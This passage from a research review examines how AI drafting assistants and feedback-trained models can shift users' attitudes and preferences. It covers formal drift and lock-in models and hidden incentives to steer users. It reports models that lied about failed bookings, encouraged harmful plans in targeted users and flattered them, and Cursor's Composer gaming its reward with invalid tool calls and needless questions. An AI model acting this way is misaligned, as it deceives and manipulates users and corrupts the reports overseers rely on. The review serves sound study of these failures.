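Jiang and colleagues' remedies only partly apply to an assistant that drafts emails. A film service can stop recommending a film after showing it a few times, but an assistant can't leave formality out of its drafts, because every email has some level of it. The assistant can vary the level, but some drafts will then suit the writer less well.

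The field experiments provide the least evidence on whether drafts change preferences. Views on gun control may be much firmer than a taste for formal emails, so the small effects on YouTube may be a poor guide to the effects of drafts. Viewers also watched other people make an argument, whereas a writer reworks the draft and sends it as their own.

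## When users' preferences move towards the model

An edit shaped by a draft doesn't show that the user's preference has changed. A changed preference should still be detectable once the draft is gone. Experimenters can test for this by having people write without the assistant after using it, or by asking about their views afterwards. They can also repeat the measurement weeks later to see whether the difference lasts. These tests need a comparison group that worked without the assistant, because tastes and opinions also change for other reasons.

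No single test can establish whether users' preferences have moved towards the model's. People may repeat a phrase out of habit without liking it any better, and a survey taken minutes after an essay may reflect arguments that are fresh in the mind rather than a lasting change in preference.

Changed texts do not by themselves show changed preferences, though researchers sometimes cite them as if they did. Wei and colleagues, whose theory assumes that preferences drift, support the assumption partly with *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote an essay, some with access to a language model. The trial compared the essays but did not measure what people wanted afterwards. Participants who relied heavily on the model felt they had lost creativity and strayed from their own voice, which suggests that their taste had not changed along with the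 text.

### Attitudes after writing with biased suggestions

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) provides the best evidence that writing with an assistant can change users' attitudes as well as their text. In its two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays in a custom word processor (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

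In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. The researchers then surveyed the participants, hiding the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

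The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. They chose to accept nothing, so they aren't a random group. But people who disagree with a suggestion are presumably more likely to reject it, which would make a shift towards the model harder to find in this group.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded opinions weeks before the writing task. GPT-4 supplied the writing suggestions, and the topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants who saw the suggestions shifted from their earlier answers towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

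Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and that three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A developer who asks users whether the drafts have changed their minds is therefore unlikely to learn much. The same research group had found similar shifts on other topics a few years earlier, and most of those participants didn't notice the bias either (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

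Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it. The biased arguments may also just come to mind more easily for a while, and a shift caused this way seems the most likely to fade. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they can't show which of these explanations is right.

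### How suggestions change what writers think of

Opinions may shift because writers see the assistant's ideas before they have developed their own. In the sequence that *Reactive Writers* derives from its interviews, a suggestion interrupts the writer's thinking, the writer judges whether they agree with it, and they then adapt it with their own wording and experiences. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them unprompted. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, since some participants wrote rebuttals.

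Bhat and colleagues, who ran the interviews, also analysed 1,291 sessions from the group's earlier experiment. About a third of the participants wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested text either praising or criticising social media. If participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were 3.97 times as high. When the analysis counted only words that participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

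These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone already writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. The random assignment gives firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about benefits. Bhat and colleagues caution that their work is "not strictly causal".

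A draft may influence writers more if they read it before forming any ideas, because they have no version of their own to edit towards. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News Explores that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

### Whether the changes last

Attitudes that shift after a single conversation with a chatbot mostly shift back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect on people's views fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. But a drafting assistant would influence its users every day.

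Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether repeated persuasion by a chatbot changes people's attitudes. The participants were 3,160 people who had already spent a month using a general-purpose chatbot platform the researchers built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

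Lack of opportunity explains much of the difference. About 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the subject. An email assistant has an opportunity in every draft, because every draft has some level of formality. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against a drift in style, but it is a reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of weeks of use. When Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

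A month of use can also change people's preferences when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI for 28 days and said before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. Compared with people assigned to non-personal conversations, those assigned to personal ones had 3 times the odds of choosing the AI at the end, and those assigned to open-ended ones had 2.25 times the odds, after adjusting for their initial preference. This induced shift was in whom people wanted to talk to, not in how they wanted a text to read.

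*PRISM-X* (2026) suggests instead that users' preferences stay stable. It showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. The test would miss any drift that people hadn't noticed. Agreeing with an old answer is also easier than rewriting it, so some people may have agreed to save effort, just as users may leave a draft unedited.

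### What people do without the assistant

Few experiments have tested how people work after they stop using a model. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. On the 7th and 30th days, everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT users' advantage in creativity had disappeared, but their ideas were still more alike than the other group's. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also ended with an unassisted test, in which people who had worked without a model throughout produced more original ideas on average.

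Researchers can also measure carry-over by collecting each person's answer before showing them the AI's. In each of 300 trials, participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. Their own judgements became more biased over the trials.

These results do concern people working unaided, but what persisted may be a habit or a narrower range of ideas rather than a preference, and the results don't cover writing style. Baumler and colleagues found that a model's style survives editing, but this describes the text and doesn't show that users' preferences changed. The evidence for induced shifts is fairly good for opinions in the short term and much thinner for style, so the drift in the email illustration is an assumption.

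### The email illustration with a moving preference

Suppose that the writer's own style moves a share b of the way towards the new draft in each round. The quantity b is the drift rate. As before, each new model imitates the latest edits, so

mₜ₊₁ = a·mₜ + (1 − a)·sₜ

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + b·(mₜ₊₁ − sₜ).

The new draft matches the email the writer has just sent, so the second equation also describes a writer whose taste moves towards the emails they send.

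Let g be the gap between the draft and the writer's style at the start of a round. The draft moves down by (1 − a)·g. The new draft is then a·g above the writer's style, so the writer moves up by a·b·g. These two movements keep the same ratio in every round, and the draft and the writer must divide the original distance in that ratio. From starting values m and s, they meet at

(a·b·m + (1 − a)·s) / (a·b + 1 − a).

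With a = 0.8, b = 0.1, m = 10 and s = 0, this gives 0.8/0.28 ≈ 2.86.

| After round | Draft | Writer's own style | Size of the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 5.52 | 1.79 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.85 | 2.46 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 2.75 | 0.07 |
| In the end | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 |

With a stronger pull of 0.95, they meet at 6.55, and the writer has done most of the moving.

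If the writer's preference had stayed fixed, the drafts would have been at 1.07 after ten rounds and the next edit would have been 0.21. The writer whose preference drifts edits less, although the drafts are further from that writer's original preference. A developer who tracks only the amount of editing would think the loop had worked better when the preference drifted.

The drafts run 10, 8, 6.56, 5.52. A writer with a fixed style of 2.86 and a pull of 0.72 would produce the same sequence, so a developer who calculates the writer's style from three successive models will get the meeting point instead.

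The meeting point also depends on the drift being permanent. Suppose the writer's style also slips 5% of the way back towards 0 in each round. The drafts and the writer can then settle only at 0, because if they agree at any other level, nothing offsets the slip. The return is slow, with the remaining distance halving about every 20 rounds. Even modest forgetting would change where the loop ends, so how long the drift lasts is worth measuring.

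### Choosing outputs instead of editing them

Wei and colleagues analyse a related loop in which users choose among outputs but can't rewrite them. Each round has these steps:

1. The model produces K outputs and a user picks one. Every output y has a list of features φ(y), scaled to length 1, and the user's preference w is a list of weights of length at most 1. The reward r(y) is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and lies between −1 and 1. The user picks each output with a probability proportional to e^(τ·r(y)), where τ is the sharpness of choice.
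2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture. A share η consists of the chosen outputs and the rest is reference data, meaning data produced without the system's influence. The new model is πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − η)·π_ref(y) + η·πₜ(y)·Hₜ(y), where Hₜ(y) is how many times more common y is among the chosen outputs than among all the outputs the model produced.
3. The preference moves a share b of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

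With K = 2, the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model. An output with reward 1 beats one with reward 0 about 73% of the time at τ = 1 and about 99% at τ = 5.

Suppose first that the developer uses no reference data, so η = 1. Under a given preference, the model can then stay the same only if all the outputs it still produces have equal rewards. Otherwise, outputs with higher rewards keep gaining probability. For each output, the loop has a fixed point where the model produces only that output and the user's preference matches the model exactly. By the lock-in theorem, if the model and the preference both start close enough to such a point, the probability of every other output shrinks geometrically to zero.

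Wei and colleagues summarise this as showing that even a slightly preferred output eventually dominates, but the theorem assumes that the output starts with a much larger advantage. When outputs have unrelated features, the model must already produce that output more than 87.5% of the time, and the user must already strongly prefer it.

Less extreme starts can also lock in, and the drift rate b can determine which output the model settles on. Suppose the model can write only one formal email and one casual one, with unrelated features. It starts by writing the formal one 90% of the time, but the user wants only the casual one. Let τ = 1 and let the user choose from a very large set. With b = 0.1, the model writes the casual email more than half the time after three rounds, and that email eventually dominates. With b = 0.5, the formal email's share falls to 72% after two rounds and then recovers,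 because by then the user has come to prefer it.

An editor in that position could write something in between, but choices, like clicks, add no new text to the log. The theory therefore fits users who pick one of several suggestions better than it fits users who rework a draft.

### Experiments on images and text

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator trained on ten classes of object, using an image classifier to help simulate the user's choices. In each round the model produced 10,000 images, the simulated user picked 5,000 at τ = 5, and the researchers trained the model on them. When the user initially preferred airplanes and there was no reference data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate in the same way when the user initially preferred cats. A second image generator shifted more slowly, reaching 58–59% airplanes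 after ten rounds in each of three runs, and its images became blurrier. GPT-2, writing news on four topics for a user who preferred sports, produced over 90% sports news after ten rounds.

The runs are good evidence that repeated choice narrows a model, but they hardly test what happens when preferences move. With b = 0.01, at most 18% of the preference could change in 20 rounds, and the user already wanted the class that won, so a fixed preference would have given much the same result. When the researchers raised b to 0.3, the preference first moved towards the model's even mix of classes, which slowed the narrowing. As airplanes became more common, the preference moved back towards them. The users were simulated and the drift was built into them, so the runs don't show whether real preferences would behave the same way.

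### Reference data as a stabiliser

With enough reference data, the starting point no longer matters. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preference always reach the same resting point if

η·(Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1,

where Lₚ = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ·e^(4τ). These constants limit how strongly a change in the model or in the preference can carry over into the next model.

The condition is extremely strict. At τ = 1, Lₚ is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 0.28%, which means more than 99.7% of the training data must be reference data. At τ = 5, the sharpness used in the experiments, the chosen outputs could make up only about one training example in ten billion. The experiments that tested the stabilising effect used η = 0.1, roughly a billion times the limit.

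Those runs were stable anyway. With 90% reference data, spread evenly over the ten classes, the image generator's output stayed close to an even mix whether the user began by wanting airplanes or cats. The theorem can't explain this, but its condition is clearly much stricter than necessary. If users chose at random, the model would eventually settle with any amount of reference data, but the condition would still require η to be below one-sixth. In the example with a formal and a casual email, if the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the model has a single resting point when η is below 1/(1 + τ/2). This limit is 67% at τ = 1 and 29% at τ = 5.

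A stable outcome may not be what the user wanted. The simulated user who began by wanting airplanes got about one airplane in ten images. In the theory, such a user's preference would eventually settle on the even mix too, so whoever selects the reference data strongly influences what users end up wanting.

Wei and colleagues treat this as a design tool. The developer sets a minimum share of certain kinds of output, and an algorithm looks for the cheapest reference data that should maintain it. To keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% each, the algorithm set the share of chosen outputs in the training data at two-thirds and filled 97% of the reference data with those four classes. All four were above 8% after 20 rounds. A similar attempt with GPT-2 aimed for 15% world news and reached 14%.

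Reference data have the same effect in the email illustration. If even a small part of each training set consists of emails written without the assistant, at formality r, the drafts and the writer's preference both converge to r. If the writer wrote those emails before using the assistant, r is 0 and the drift reverses. If they come from a company archive at formality 4, both converge to 4, even though the writer began at 0. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the remaining distance to r eventually halves about every 23 rounds if a tenth of the data are reference emails, and about every 8 rounds if half are.

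## The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

In the email illustration so far, the writer's preference has moved towards the drafts only because the drafts happened to be formal. Nobody optimised for this drift, and training would have been the same if the writer's style couldn't change. Steering, by contrast, is a shift that training rewards. Drafts that change the user earn more reward over time, so training makes them more common. One of Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommenders steered its user by design. An email assistant could do something similar without anyone designing it to and without the model planning it.

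A shift in a user's preferences is drift if training would favour the same drafts even if those preferences couldn't change. If training favours the drafts only because the user changes, it is rewarding steering.

The argument that training on edits rewards steering has five premises:

- The reward depends on how much users edit.
- How much users edit depends on their preferences.
- Drafts change those preferences.
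- Some preferences are cheaper to serve than others.
- Training credits a draft for its later effects.

### How long steering takes to pay off

Suppose the assistant in the email illustration can already match the writer's style at 0, so the writer doesn't need to correct its formality. But casual emails are full of shared jokes and half-finished conversations that the assistant gets wrong. Fixing these mistakes takes 1 unit of editing per draft. Formal emails follow a template, so the same kind of mistake takes only 0.2 units to fix.

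The assistant could instead hold every draft at 10. With a pull of a = 0.8 and a drift rate of b = 0.1, correcting the formality of the first draft takes 2 units of editing, and this cost shrinks by a tenth after each draft. Counting drafts from t = 0, the cost of draft t is 0.2 + 2·0.9ᵗ, and the first T drafts cost

0.2T + 20(1 − 0.9ᵀ).

Serving the writer at 0 costs T.

| Number of drafts | Total cost, drafts at 0 | Total cost, drafts at 10 | Writer's style after drafts at 10 |
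|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| 22 | 22 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| 23 | 23 | 22.8 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Steering leads to a lower total penalty when the horizon is at least 23 drafts. Myopic training, which rewards each output only for its immediate feedback, favors the casual draft because its immediate penalty is 1, compared with 2.2 for steering. Many reinforcement learning methods fall between these two cases and multiply the penalty for each later draft by a further factor γ. With this discounting, steering leads to a lower total penalty when γ is above about 0.94.

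Myopic training can still entrench a shift that began by accident. Suppose the assistant can draft only at 0 or 10, and its first four drafts are at 10 because the old model usually drafted there. The writer's style is now 3.4. Another draft at 10 would take 1.51 units of editing effort, while a draft at 0 would take 1.69 because the writer would have to make it more formal. From here on, even myopic training reinforces the formal draft. The writer ends up in the same place as under steering, although training never rewarded a draft for changing the writer's style.

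### Objections to the premises

Reward often doesn't depend on how much users edit. Training on imitation or preference pairs gives a draft no credit for needing few edits. Some developers also avoid training directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes models of user signals as too easy to exploit for direct training. Its developers used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Ranking still favours whatever users react well to, but it applies less pressure than direct training. How much users edit does matter when developers reward low editing or use it to choose between models.

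Edits depend on both the writer's preferences and the pull of the draft, which may be much easier to change. If more fluent wording raised the pull from 0.8 to 0.95, a draft at 10 would need 0.5 units of editing for formality and 0.2 for mistakes. That is less editing than a draft at 0, where the writer wants it, would need, and it holds from the first email onwards with no change in the writer's preferences. Training to minimize editing would therefore probably find drafts that discourage editing before it found drafts that steer people's preferences, though the writer would still be poorly served.

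There is little evidence that drafts change writers' style preferences, and shifts that fade are less useful to the system. Suppose that with each draft the writer's style moves a tenth of the way towards 10 and also a twentieth of the way back to 0. Steering then benefits the system only over 67 or more drafts. If the two rates are equal, the style settles at 5, each formal draft incurs a penalty of 1.2, and steering never benefits the system.

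The difference in how much editing casual and formal emails need is also an assumption. If both need the same amount, moving the writer takes up to 20 units of editing and saves none later. If the difference is 0.1 units per draft instead of 0.8, steering needs a horizon of about 200 drafts to reduce total editing. A better assistant might eliminate the difference.

A comparison between models can mislead when one of them receives harder requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) constructs an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but one writes excellent drafts far more often, and an excellent draft encourages the user to try something harder next. On hard requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. Over two requests, the better model still has a lower average success rate, 81.1% against 86.7%,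 because it receives most of the hard ones. Users in this example change what they ask for rather than what they like, but in either case a model can raise its score by steering people towards whatever it does well.

The remaining premise is that training credits a draft for its later effects. Standard RLHF appears not to, because it scores each answer on its own. An early study examined whether that protection is reliable.

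### What myopic training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed, and a learner that actually behaves that way pursues it. In the email illustration, the incentive to steer is present over 23 or more drafts, but hidden from training that scores one draft at a time.

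Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which algorithms keep such an incentive hidden. These are environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

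Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 on the next move, so a myopic learner should defect. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation here stands for steering, because the learner accepts a lower reward now to face an easier situation later.

Learners trained in the ordinary way did defect. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which works as follows:

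1. Several learners train in parallel, each rewarded only for its current move.
2. After a fixed interval, the algorithm measures how well each one is doing.
3. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
4. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and training resumes.

With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Some had cooperated by chance, and their earlier moves raised their reward when they were measured, so the algorithm copied them. This happened even when the interval was a single move, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too. Selection among the learners revealed an incentive that their myopic training had hidden, since no individual learner was ever rewarded for the future effects of its moves.

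In the other unit test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for each. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Ordinary training again passed, and population-based training often failed. The learner was trained only to predict accurately, and imitating edits is also a prediction task, so it isn't automatically safe once developers select among models.

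Failure can occur even without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of the dilemma, even with γ, the weight on future reward, set to 0. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its rewards were 0 for cooperating after cooperating or −0.5 for defecting after defecting. As a result, its value estimates for the two actions became about equal. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

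A less artificial experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when the top article suited them better. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The additional shift appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the environment, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such a shift but doesn't measure how readily real readers' interests change.

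They also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a learner that makes its environment easier benefits the next learner there. Swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to the ordinary result, except that small populations with very short intervals still showed up to 20% cooperation. It did not work well in the news recommender.

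Companies rarely train language models in populations like these, but they do compare versions on live users and release the winner. Suppose a company in the email illustration tests a model that drafts at 0 against one that drafts at 10, and each writer keeps the same model throughout. Over 20 drafts, the casual model wins because it needs 20 units of editing, compared with 21.6 for the other model. Over 30 drafts, it loses because it needs 30 units, compared with 25.2. The test can therefore introduce a time horizon that training lacks, set by how long the test runs.

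Discarding early data makes this worse. Experimenters often drop the first part of a test so that the novelty of a new version doesn't distort the result. If the company drops the first ten of 20 drafts, the formal model wins by 6.5 to 10, because the data no longer include the drafts in which changing the writer counted against it. Li warns that this practice gives more weight to later interactions, when each model has had more time to change what users do.

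Release decisions still apply weaker selection than these experiments did. Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations and more frequent replacement, while a company that compares two or three versions may have none that steers users. The experiments are from 2020 and used tiny models, so they show that the mechanism can operate but not how often it does.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

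Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what larger models learn from user reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs examples labeled good or bad instead of pairs, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

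Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political views.

In these runs every user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, so the researchers had only a fraction of users reward them in that setting. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while it behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who looked at the average conversation would have seen almost nothing wrong.

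When another language model filtered out bad conversations, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm. It improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem before.

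Most of this behaviour exploited preferences that users already had. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and immediate approval was enough to produce the behaviour. The closest case to steering involved users who were undecided about a harmful action. The model's advice made them more likely to go ahead, those who did had a good experience, and their later ratings rose. But the researchers had specified the good experience themselves, and they call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. These experiments, which involved no real users, suggest that models are likely to game user approval when some users reward it, but they leave long-horizon steering almost untested.

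A follow-up shows that targeting depends on what the model can infer about each user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community decides whether they were at fault.

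When the model couldn't see what users wanted, it became more likely to side with posters in general, though it could still tell who was at fault as well as before. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised its support for at-fault posters by 3–4 points. Asking for honesty didn't measurably protect against this, since support rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked and 13 for those who didn't. When users' wishes were visible during training, the model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and supported other at-fault posters less than the original model had.

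Standard benchmarks did not detect the change here either. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also supported them more than the base models did, although those models differ from their bases in several ways.

A writing assistant can often see a user's earlier emails, so it may be closer to the case where users' wishes are visible. A model that sees only the current request is closer to the case where they are hidden. If some users seldom edit polished formal drafts and the model can't identify those users, training on edit cost might make its drafts more formal for everyone. This is an inference about edits from results on spoken approval, and neither study measured whether users' own preferences changed.

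### Cursor's training on edits

The most detailed public accounts of training on programmers' edits come from Cursor, a coding tool that became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. One part of it, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains it. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

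0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. The method needs on-policy data, meaning feedback on the same version of the model that is being trained. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is an improvement, and the feedback loop worked as its designers intended. But the simplified reward could also favour trivial suggestions. A suggestion to close a bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time earns an average reward of 0.70, while a useful but uncertain change that they accept 30% of the time earns 0.05. Cursor's actual reward takes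 the size of a suggestion into account, which should reduce this problem.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes retraining it on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a live comparison, the model's changes persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor calls the agent's changes edits, but this report calls them drafts, so persistence is roughly the negative of edit cost. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a closely related measure, the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods. Both measures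 can be high because the code is good or because nobody has looked at it again.

Composer exploited its reward in at least two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

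In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes to code, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Suppose, for illustration, that a change earns 1 if it survives and −1 if the user rewrites it, while a question earns 0. A change with a 20% chance of surviving then averages −0.6, so asking a question is the better choice even when the request is perfectly clear. Cursor says the rate of code changes would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor altered the reward to stabilise the rate.

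In this case, a model gamed an edit signal in a real product, which shows that reward can rise for the wrong reasons. It does not show that users' preferences changed. The programmers wanted working code throughout, and the model reduced its penalties by giving them fewer changes to correct. Composer also received feedback within about an hour of suggesting a change, far too soon to reward a gradual shift in how someone likes their code written. Cursor expects that interval to grow as agents take on longer tasks.

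### Whether real users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploits are more likely to be caught. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas people with work to do are "less forgiving", and each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. This is true but assumes the point in dispute, since a reward that captured what users want could not be gamed.

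The reply has some merit. A programmer who asks for a fix and gets a question or an error has good reason to complain, and a company that retrains every few hours can respond quickly. But Cursor says it "caught this through monitoring" when Composer began asking many more questions, and does not credit user complaints. Users' frustration with the broken tool calls could not lower the reward, because the company had discarded those examples. Users can expose a fault only if the developer records their reaction and interprets it correctly.

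Meta's chatbot provides similar evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it partly on "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, users gave 28% more hearts to the model trained with the most weight on this signal. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight on the reactions produced a model that kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so training on hearts rewarded the model for saying goodbye, and the reactions themselves did not reveal the problem.

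Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They also propose using predicted reactions to decide which models to release. Model selection, the step that revealed the hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' work, would then depend partly on a signal tied to users' later behaviour. However, Han and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot had changed anyone's preferences.

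Real feedback can also push in opposite directions in different products. *CharacterFlywheel* found that users seldom give a thumbs up to an early clarifying question, so a model of those reactions favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward favoured asking questions over making changes. In both cases, the direction depended on how the developer had turned reactions into numbers, not on whether clarifying questions help the user.

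Other developers share Cursor's confidence. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that feedback from real users reduces gaming because it reflects their preferences directly. In live tests, training on that feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Better recommendations would likely raise watch time, but so would recommendations that exploit viewers' habits, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

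Users may also catch fewer errors as assistants do more of the work. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the emerging bottleneck now that agents can work on several tasks in parallel. Code that users leave unchanged because they have no time to check it still counts as code that persists.

Even attentive users would not report steering, because it leaves them satisfied. If the assistant in the email illustration holds its drafts at 10, the writer does 2.2 units of editing on the first draft and 0.4 on the 23rd. A company that retrained every five hours and sent this writer one draft a day would have released about a hundred models by then, each with a slightly better record than the last.

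## Penalising the preference shift a system induces

Each of those releases would look like an improvement, because the developer scores drafts by the preferences the writer has at the time. One remedy is to also score them by preferences the assistant did not shape. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed this idea for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their method predicts how a new recommender would change its users, compares that change with one the developer trusts, and penalises the difference during training.

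### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

The method describes each item x and the user's preferences u as lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives u·x, the value of the item to the user, which the paper calls engagement. At each step the recommender shows a slate (a selection of items), the user picks one, and the user's preferences may change. The log contains slates and choices but no preferences, so the researchers have to assume a rule that links the two:

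P(user picks x) ∝ (share of the slate that is x) · e^(β·u·x).

This is the rule in Wei and colleagues' model, except for the share of the slate, with β as the sharpness of choice. Without such a rule, a click on a horror film could reflect either a strong taste for horror or a nearly random choice.

The researchers then train a neural network as follows:

1. The network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each preference the user might now have.
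2. The choice rule combines these probabilities with the next slate to predict the next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that users really made more probable.

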